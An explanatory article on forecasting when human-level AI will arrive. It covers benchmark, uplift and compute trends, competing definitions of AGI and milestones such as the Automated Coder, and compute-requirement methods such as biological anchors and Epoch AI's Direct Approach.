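# Dating human-level AI: what benchmark and compute trends imply for 2027 to 2033

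## What a timeline forecast is made of

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Most forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at about human level. Forecasters define AGI differently, however, and some prefer other milestones. Published dates range from 2027 to well past 2050.

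Data-based forecasts have four parts. The *target* is the event that will count as the arrival of human-level AI. Nobody can measure the distance to it directly, so the forecaster chooses an *indicator*, a quantity that researchers can measure now, such as a test score or the amount of computation used to train a new model. The *trend* is how fast the indicator has been changing. The *bridge* is the claim that the target has arrived once the indicator reaches a certain value.

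Suppose that at the start of 2027 AI can finish bookkeeping jobs that take a person one working day, and that the length of job it can finish doubles every two years. Ana and Ben both accept these figures. Ana will call AI a human-level bookkeeper when it can finish a four-day job. That takes two doublings, or four years, so her date is 2031. Ben is waiting for most small firms to hand over their books to AI. He allows ten more years for regulators and cautious owners, so his date is 2041.

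Ben could adopt Ana's target and still forecast 2041, because he distrusts her bridge from test jobs to real ones. The test jobs come with complete files and clear instructions, while real clients lose receipts and change their minds. Ben thinks an AI would need to be able to finish 128-day test jobs to handle four-day real ones, and 128 days is seven doublings away, or fourteen years. Measuring the trend more accurately would not resolve their disagreements about the target and the bridge.

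Real forecasters disagree in both of these ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it spreads into everyday products and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are dating different events. Wiblin raises a doubt similar to Ben's about the bridge in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026. He argues that AI does much worse on messy tasks, such as running a café, than on clean ones with clear instructions and quick feedback, and that no existing test shows whether the gap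 is closing. Several popular indicators also rely on coding, which is only one part of AI research.

A real forecast can be almost as simple as Ana's. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a three-number method for dating an Automated Coder (AC). An AC is AI so useful for coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The indicator is uplift, how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The group's Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the AC around May 2028 if development goes as fast as technically feasible.

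The forecast date depends a good deal on the starting value. Kokotajlo's 2 is a judgement that weighs two conflicting estimates, among other evidence. An experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, while a survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic averaged 4. The same arithmetic gives May 2029 with a starting value of 1.2 and September 2027 with 4.

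### What forecasters measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020. By 2024, Sarma and colleagues report, several models had passed 86%, close to the roughly 90% that human experts reach. Scores this near the top no longer separate one model from another, a problem known as saturation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that scores at the bottom have the same problem, because a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. A single benchmark therefore gives a usable trend only while models are scoring in the middle of its scale. Tracking progress for longer requires joining several benchmarks together or using another indicator.

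Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has no such ceiling. Its link to performance comes from scaling laws, regular relationships between what goes into training and how good the resulting model is. In the best-known form, which Jared Kaplan and others described in 2020, a model's error falls as a power of compute, so every doubling of compute cuts the error by the same fraction. If the exponent were 0.05, each doubling would cut the error by about 3.4%.

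Scaling laws usually forecast a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from large amounts of text. But pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A forecaster who begins with a scaling law still needs a way to estimate from loss what useful work a model can do.

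Developers also learn to get more out of the same compute through better model designs and training methods, which is called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI, the research group that published *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Effective compute combines both sources of growth by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. If a developer quadruples training compute in a year when algorithms become six times more efficient, effective compute grows 24-fold.

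That figure is less reliable than it looks. As the AI Futures Project points out, "the same capability" has no meaning until someone chooses a way to measure capability, so any flaws in the chosen benchmark also affect the estimate of effective compute.

### Reading the trend

A quantity grows exponentially when each doubling takes the same time. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, this growth is a straight line, and a rise in a score from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists a failure to appreciate this among the reasons Todd's forecasts from early 2025 were too slow. Another reason was the choice of which past period to extrapolate from. Progress had sped up after 2024 and the faster pace continued, but Todd had been unsure that it would and often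 forecast a rate midway between the old and new ones.

Growth is faster than exponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before. If each doubling in the bookkeeping example takes 10% less time than the last, Ana's date moves only from the start of 2031 to late 2030, but Ben's seven doublings take a little over ten years, and his date moves from 2041 to 2037. The shape of the curve matters most for distant targets. If this pattern continued without limit, infinitely many doublings would fit into twenty years.

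One popular indicator is the time horizon, the length of task, in human expert working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. The AI Futures Project says it is unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. It also says that people disagree strongly about how far the trend will bend upward, which leads to vastly different dates. It cites these problems as a reason to look for other indicators, such as uplift.

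### Median, mode and range

Since nobody knows when AGI will arrive, a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. One forecaster might give it a 14% chance of arriving in 2027, 18% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and split the remaining 48% between later years and the possibility that it never arrives. The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, falls in autumn 2030, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. Medians in AGI forecasts tend to be later than modes because AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive very late.

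Confusing the two has produced misleading news. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI far surpasses people by the end of 2027. In a 2026 AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to the mode, and that Kokotajlo's median had already moved later by publication. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the medians that April were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Both were for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

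By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved to December 2030, about two and a half years later than his earlier median. The change looks like three and a half years when measured from his old mode, 2027. The Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers had mixed measures in this way, comparing the old modal year with newer figures that were not modes.

A probability range shows how unsure the forecaster is. An 80% range leaves a 10% chance on each side, and for the imaginary forecaster above it would begin in 2027 and might end in 2060 or later. Forecasters often widen the range their calculations produce, because the calculations may be wrong. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, another member of the AI Futures Project, got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 from the project's model. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures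 to 60% and 80%.

### From compute to benchmarks

The earliest forecasters to use data compared computers with brains. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil argued that human-level AI would follow once ordinary hardware matched the brain's computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, developed this idea into a fuller model called Biological Anchors. Cotra used quantities such as the computation a brain performs in a lifetime to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra then projected when developers could afford that much compute. The median forecast was around 2050. Two years later Cotra moved it to around 2040, after algorithms and compute had both advanced faster than expected. Epoch AI's Direct Approach of 2023 also based its forecast on compute,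 but it used scaling laws instead of biology to derive an upper limit on the compute required.

As models became able to do substantial work, forecasters began to extrapolate from measures of their performance. METR published its time-horizon trend in 2025, and by 2026 forecasters were also using uplift and the revenue of AI companies. The weak point of a benchmark forecast is the guess about what score would amount to human-level AI, whereas Cotra had to guess how much compute would be enough to produce it.

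### Why 2027 to 2033 is in dispute

Many recent medians fall between 2027 and 2033. Sarma and colleagues report that in early 2026 the median on the forecasting platform Metaculus was about 2033 for AGI, under criteria easier to meet than many definitions. Epoch AI's Direct Approach also gave about 2033, for transformative AI. The newest forecasts are near the early end of the range. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. An SAR is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI. The update puts the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Such forecasts can change quickly, since as recently as January Lifland's median for TED-AI was the start of 2035.

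Compute growth may also slow during these years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. In their model, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so halving one halves the other. The model projects that AI will reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute continues on its past trend.

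Their model assumes that research labour, human or artificial, does not limit progress in algorithms. Lifland and colleagues instead expect AI to do more and more of the research and so speed up its own improvement. Much of the argument about the 2027 to 2033 window is over whether that acceleration will arrive before compute becomes harder to add, and how strong it will be.

Forecasters use several kinds of evidence. Theoretical estimates address how much computation human-level AI needs. Measured trends cover compute, algorithms, the length of tasks that AI can complete, and scales that combine many benchmarks. In controlled tests, researchers compare people working with and without AI to examine directly how benchmark results carry over to real work. Evidence from inside AI companies includes staff surveys and outside reviews such as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration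 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Simulation models turn assumptions about compute, research and automation into a range of dates. Surveys, expert panels and prediction platforms collect the judgement of many people, often without asking how they reached it. Forecasts whose dates have passed can be checked to see who expected too much or too little.

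## What would count as arrival

People can check a forecast of AGI only if they agree on whether AGI has arrived, and they often disagree. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither specified a definition or a test. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego have also argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists, Johnson reports for the university. But ARC Prize, which runs one of the tests on which Astra did best, said it was not claiming that the model was AGI, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (Wu Jiangfeng, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the announcements.

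The term "artificial general intelligence" has never had one settled meaning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces it to 1997, when Mark Gubrud applied it to systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do nearly any work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 as a book title. The book's definition stressed self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve new problems.

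### Generality, skill, reliability and cost

"Human-level general intelligence" combines four properties that an AI can have separately. Generality is how many kinds of task it can do, skill level is how well it does them compared with people, reliability is how often it succeeds, and cost is how expensive the work is compared with paying a person. An AI bookkeeper might handle payroll, invoices and tax returns, usually do each as well as an average bookkeeper, make a serious mistake in one job out of ten, and cost three times a bookkeeper's wage. It would be human-level under some definitions but not others.

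*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to separate generality from performance. It sorts systems into a grid with six levels of performance and two of generality. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

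| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator | Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
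| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The percentiles cover only people who have the relevant skill, so an AI's written English is compared with that of literate, fluent adults. A system is rated at the level it meets or exceeds on most tasks, though it may do much better on some. In September 2023 ChatGPT could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level but was at the Emerging level on most other tasks, including mathematics, so Morris and colleagues classed it as Emerging AGI. It was already general, though well short of human-level, whereas the computer Deep Blue was far better than nearly all people at chess but could do nothing else.

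No single row of the grid is "human-level". Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best fits many earlier conceptions of AGI, but they place OpenAI's definition, outperforming people at most valuable work, nearer to Exceptional AGI. Two forecasters who both say "AGI by 2030" may therefore mean systems two levels apart.

The grid also has only two columns for generality, so a model that excels at all of mathematics and programming but struggles with office work fits neither well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), instead use five grades of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. Their criticism of the two-column version appears in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes.

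Morris and colleagues treat reliability as part of performance, but their levels don't specify a required success rate. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 70 minutes at 80%. Errors also compound over a long job. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a ten-step job without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

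### Definitions based on mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental skills. To measure this, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from how scores on many different tests vary together. The paper takes ten abilities from the theory and assigns each 10 points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

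GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 points for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning about new problems and 6 for hearing. It got 4 each for working memory, vision and retrieving what it knew, and 3 for speed. Both models got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

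The total can mislead because a model with full marks in nine abilities and no long-term memory would still score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this amnesia would severely limit the model, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the scores, because exceptional strength in one ability can then hide the complete absence of another. A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores' product, would cut GPT-5's total from 57% to zero. Choosing between the two formulas means deciding how far an AI's other strengths can make up for an ability it lacks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies another gap in the definition, which excludes the ability to act autonomously but leaves open whether a model may rely on a person's prompting to do well.

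Burnell and colleagues, who also worked at Google DeepMind, propose a different list of ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). They would compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. On any task that takes training, beating the median of that sample is easier than reaching Competent AGI, because most adults cannot do accounts or write software at all. Burnell and colleagues describe one possible profile in which a system beats the median in all ten faculties, and a much stronger one in which it reaches the 99th percentile in all of them. They have not yet assessed any real system this way, because good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are largely missing.

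They also want evaluators to test a whole system, including its tools, instead of the bare model. The result then depends on the software around the model. Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, given the learner's prior knowledge and amount of practice, rather than as a collection of skills. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his 2019 argument that enough training data can give a system skill without giving it any general ability to reason. Suppose two beginners reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this definition. Efficiency is a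 matter of degree, so dating AGI this way requires a threshold, such as learning unfamiliar games in as few moves as the median person.

### Definitions based on work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues adopt a similar definition but require only performance at or above human level. METR lists a $100 billion earnings threshold among definitions that focus on economic effects, and OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered using that much profit as their test.

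Surveys of AI researchers ask about two targets. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a definition that *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) repeats. Full automation of labour arrives when all human occupations are fully automatable. Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet in the survey conducted in 2023, the median forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation requiring deployment as well as capability, but an occupation can be automatable before anyone automates it. Some of the 69-year difference probably comes from how people react to the two phrasings.

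The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's unusually detailed definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The comparison is with how well people worked in 2025, and running the AI may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the panel agrees that it exists. A footnote to the same results instead defines AGI as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That version raises the skill level but drops the cost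 limit and the requirement that the system meet the standard in every occupation.

Metaculus defines arrival by a list of feats, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies. One unified system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges question it by text, image and audio and try to expose it as a machine. It must also assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using robotic hardware, and show high competence in diverse fields of expertise. The fuller criteria on Longterm Wiki require only one successful demonstration each for the car and the Turing test, so an AI could qualify even if it failed at both most of the time. An older and easier Metaculus question requires passing a weaker Turing test and scoring 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding.

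The AI Futures Project has largely given up the word AGI in favour of narrower milestones. It still needed exact tests for its simulations, and the end notes to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) spell them out:

- An Automated Coder (AC), working today without human coders, would be as productive as an AI company's human coders working without AI. It may use 5% of the company's compute.
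- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must also qualify as an AC. Its research taste, meaning its skill in choosing experiments and learning from them, must equal that of a research staff who are all as good as the company's best researcher. It may use 1% of the compute for this.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them on half of the country's AI compute.

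The compute limits effectively limit cost. An AC or an SAR doesn't have to be good at law, medicine or accounting, so a forecast of SAR in 2027 is not a forecast of AGI in 2027 under most of the other definitions. TED-AI is much closer to those definitions, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AGI as TED-AI in its charts.

### How the models of late 2026 measure up

AI now proves famous theorems, but its results in other areas are much weaker. Wu reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office procedures. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks.

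Competent AGI is the most demanding general definition that these models could plausibly be said to meet. They surpass the median skilled adult in mathematics and much of programming, and probably in many other tasks that have clear instructions. It is hard to say whether these make up "most cognitive tasks", because Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks for future researchers to write. Their definition also requires abilities such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help.

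Proving theorems does not raise a model's total score under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. Progress has to come from the weaker abilities, and memory still looks like an obstacle. Huxiu reports that Astra invents its own notation to keep track of an unfamiliar environment but discards it afterwards, so it cannot build on it in later tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra used fewer actions than the median human, which is strong evidence of efficient learning in Chollet's sense, though only within one family of games.

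LEAP's definition is much further off, because AI has to excel in every non-physical occupation, including the one it masters last. HLMI is further still if "every task" includes physical work. Part of the Metaculus list is probably within reach, since a related question by the user isinlor (2020), about competence across fields of expertise, resolved in June 2025. But the list's model car task tests robotics, where a language model's strengths help less. The AC may be close, since Lifland and colleagues expect an SAR during 2027 and every SAR must also be an AC.

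| Definition | Breadth | Skill level | Reliability and cost | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI, from Morris and colleagues | Most non-physical tasks | Median skilled adult | No fixed success rate or cost | Nearly or arguably met |
| AGI score of 100%, from Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | Well-educated adult | Penalty for made-up facts; no cost limit | Not met |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | Unfamiliar tasks | No threshold | Counts the experience needed | Strong on some new games |
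| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | High autonomy; no cost limit | Not met |
| HLMI | Every task | Better than workers | Cheaper than workers | Far off |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Enough to replace workers | Little beyond "fully automatable" | Far off |
| LEAP | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Up to five times human cost | Far off |
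| Metaculus | Conversation, expertise, robotic assembly | Within reach of some humans | One demonstration can be enough; no cost limit | Partly met |
| AC | Coding at an AI company | Equal to all its human coders | 5% of company compute | Probably near |
| SAR | AI research | Best human researchers | 1% of company compute, plus the AC's share | Not met |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top human experts | Limits on national compute | Not met |

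### Economic or cognitive definitions

The main argument for economic definitions is that they track the effects on jobs and companies that make people care about AGI. Morris and colleagues, who prefer a cognitive approach, acknowledge that economic value is a possible yardstick and assumes nothing about how the AI works. Astra's uneven results strengthen the case, since anyone who judged Astra by mathematics alone would badly overestimate its usefulness in an office.

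Critics reply that money is a poor measure of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Morris and colleagues add that some kinds of intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. They also object to requiring deployment before a system counts as AGI, because laws or social resistance could keep a capable system out of use for years.

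These objections are strong against a profit threshold but much weaker against a definition based on which jobs an AI could do. TED-AI avoids the problem of slow adoption by assuming that the AI arrives in today's economy and has three months to prepare. LEAP uses a 2025 baseline, so the bar does not rise as workers themselves get better with AI. But it requires commercial availability, so a model that met every other condition would not count while its developer kept it for internal use.

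Cognitive definitions better explain why an AI fails. Low scores on office tasks might come from poor memory, poor planning or weak vision, and a forecaster would want to know which, because researchers may fix one sooner than another. Burnell and colleagues see cognitive tests, which explain failures, as complementary to tests in real workplaces, which predict economic effects.

Machines may not need the same abilities as people. Burnell and colleagues accept that some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to AI. A model with no long-term memory can reread its notes or search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are inefficient and break down on jobs that require weeks of accumulated context. This can be tested on long jobs, and if models with good notes come to handle projects lasting months, a score of zero for memory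 storage will matter little to a forecaster interested in employment. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, so a forecast of economic effects should use a definition based on work.

### Whether one threshold is useful

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues against AGI as a target, and its long table of incompatible definitions shows how little people agree on what the term means. The term has also lost a practical use. Huxiu reports that OpenAI and Microsoft once had contract terms that depended on the arrival of AGI, but have since replaced this trigger with a fixed period. Brockman told reporters that AGI was now more of a concept for OpenAI's mission.

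AGI may also have no identifiable moment of arrival. Wu cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that AGI will blend into existing growth so smoothly that nobody will be able to identify a turning point, even in hindsight. And some of the most important consequences do not depend on AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could come before or after it, including AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and AI that can do all AI research without people. Someone preparing for either needs a date for that particular ability.

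The levels in the DeepMind grid and milestones such as the AC and SAR are attempts to replace one vague threshold with several clearer ones, but they still leave room for argument. A company is unlikely to dismiss all its programmers to test whether it has an AC, so people will have to judge from indirect evidence. A broad threshold also has advantages. LEAP can ask its panel the same question every year and see how opinion changes, which would be impossible if it changed the target whenever a more interesting milestone appeared.

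Better definitions alone will not bring forecasters into agreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, even when they use the same definition. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much computation human-level AI would need and how quickly developers can supply it.

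## Estimating how much computation human-level AI needs

A forecaster can put a date on human-level AI without measuring how good today's models are, by estimating how much computation would be enough to train such an AI and then finding the year in which a developer could afford it. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 FLOP, a one followed by 23 zeros. If human-level AI needed 10^33 FLOP and the compute available for one training run grew tenfold every year from GPT-3's level, developers could afford it in 2030.

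Better algorithms lower the requirement over time, so an estimate has to say which year's algorithms it assumes.

### Biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation transformative AI (TAI) would need with 2020 algorithms. TAI here means AI that could raise economic growth from roughly 3% a year to 30%.

The estimate begins with the brain, which performs perhaps 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra guessed that an AI would need ten times as much, because the network designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than nature's. The ratio of computation to size in existing networks implies that such an AI would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. That is slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

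Larger networks need more training examples, and some examples cost more than others. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once whether it was right, while a model that runs a business might wait months to learn whether a decision was good. Cotra calls this waiting time the effective horizon length and measures it in subjective seconds, the time that would pass for a model working at human speed. The full formula is:

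training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation per subjective second, H is the horizon length and P is the number of parameters. K and α are constants that set how many examples a network of that size needs.

Cotra applied the formula to an AI that learns new video games as quickly as a person does. She assumed a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the network needs about 65 billion training examples. If each lasts an hour, training takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which Cotra priced at $200 million.

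Cotra was least sure of the horizon length for transformative AI and thought anything from a second to several years was plausible. The argument for years is that a transformative AI would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution shaped that ability over whole generations. Cotra therefore used three ranges of horizon length and added three estimates based on other biological quantities.

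| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training tasks of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Training tasks of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Training tasks of hours to decades | 10^38 | 15% |
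| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | No estimate | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 FLOP per second over a billion seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, mainly because AI models need far more data than children do. Cotra then largely ruled out amounts of compute that companies could already afford, because nobody had built transformative AI with them, and this raised the median to 10^28 FLOP. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with about the brainpower of a nematode worm (10^4 FLOP per second), over 10^16 seconds.

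The medium-horizon anchor has 35% of the weight on either side of it, so the combined median is close to 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

### From a requirement to a date

The 2020 forecast assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the leading economy's GDP. It also assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. These assumptions produced the median of about 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that the forecast gave an 18% chance by 2036, and that Cotra's conservative settings moved the median to 2090 and the aggressive settings moved it to 2040.

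Cotra later moved the forecast to about 2040, partly because the target had become easier. By 2022 Cotra thought that an AI able to do most AI research would be enough, because it would quickly lead to AI that could do the rest. This change also made short training tasks more plausible. The original forecast had also underestimated compute per dollar in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

The largest error was in the forecast of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) traces it to Cotra's main source. Hernandez and Brown had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise directly for something that did not exist. Cotra therefore forecast progress of about 30% a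 year, but the actual rate was about 200%. The AlexNet result was a poor guide because its task was already easy by then, and efficiency improves faster on hard tasks.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Going from 10^23 to 3 × 10^34 FLOP takes about 21 years at the first rate and 11 at the second, so the date moves from 2041 to 2031. (Cotra's own median was later than 2041 because spending growth slows in the model.) Tom Davidson published a fuller model in 2023 that lets AI speed up AI research, and its median for AGI was 2043. John Crox made a similar correction to that model in 2025, using growth rates from Epoch AI, and the result was 2030.

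The corrected dates still depend on Cotra's guess about the requirement, which nobody has confirmed.

### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, objected that biological anchors spread the compute requirement over more than 20 orders of magnitude and yield no testable predictions about weaker AI. Their alternative, Epoch AI's Direct Approach, estimates how much training a language model needs before an expert can't tell its work from a person's. They assume that a model that passes this test is at least as competent as the people it imitates.

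They use a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) of human text, on average. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from experiments. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of E, because human text is not fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, and their sum is the gap between the model's loss and a perfect predictor's.

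The gap also determines how much text a judge needs to tell the model from a human writer. An ideal judge would know exactly how likely each is to produce any passage. Each token of human text gives this judge a little evidence that a human wrote it, on average an amount equal to the gap. The evidence adds up across tokens, so halving the gap doubles the amount of text the judge has to read.

Suppose that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a gap of 0.2. A judge who starts undecided and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so at 0.2 per token, the judge needs 11 tokens on average. Human judges miss most of the clues, so suppose they need 50 times as much text, or 550 tokens, which is about a page.

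Suppose transformative work requires a model to go undetected for 22,000 tokens, the length of a very long scientific paper. Because the text is 40 times as long, the gap must be 40 times smaller. If α and β are both 0.3 and the developer splits compute optimally between parameters and data, the gap is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Making the gap 40 times smaller then requires about 5 × 10^10 times as much compute, or 5 × 10^34 FLOP in total.

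This is close to Cotra's median, but small changes in the assumptions would change it greatly. If the model had to go undetected for ten times as much text, it would need nearly five million times as much computation. Barnett and Besiroglu based the required length on guesses by Epoch AI staff, which ranged from about 3,000 to 142,000 tokens even without the top and bottom 15%. The equivalent range for how many times slower people are than an ideal judge was 10 to 290.

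The result is an upper bound because perfect imitation is harder than competence. A Go program can beat every human while playing moves no human would choose. Barnett's own estimates were below this bound. *A proposed method for forecasting AI* quotes a comment that estimates the requirement at 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and gives 10^40 as a reasonable hard limit.

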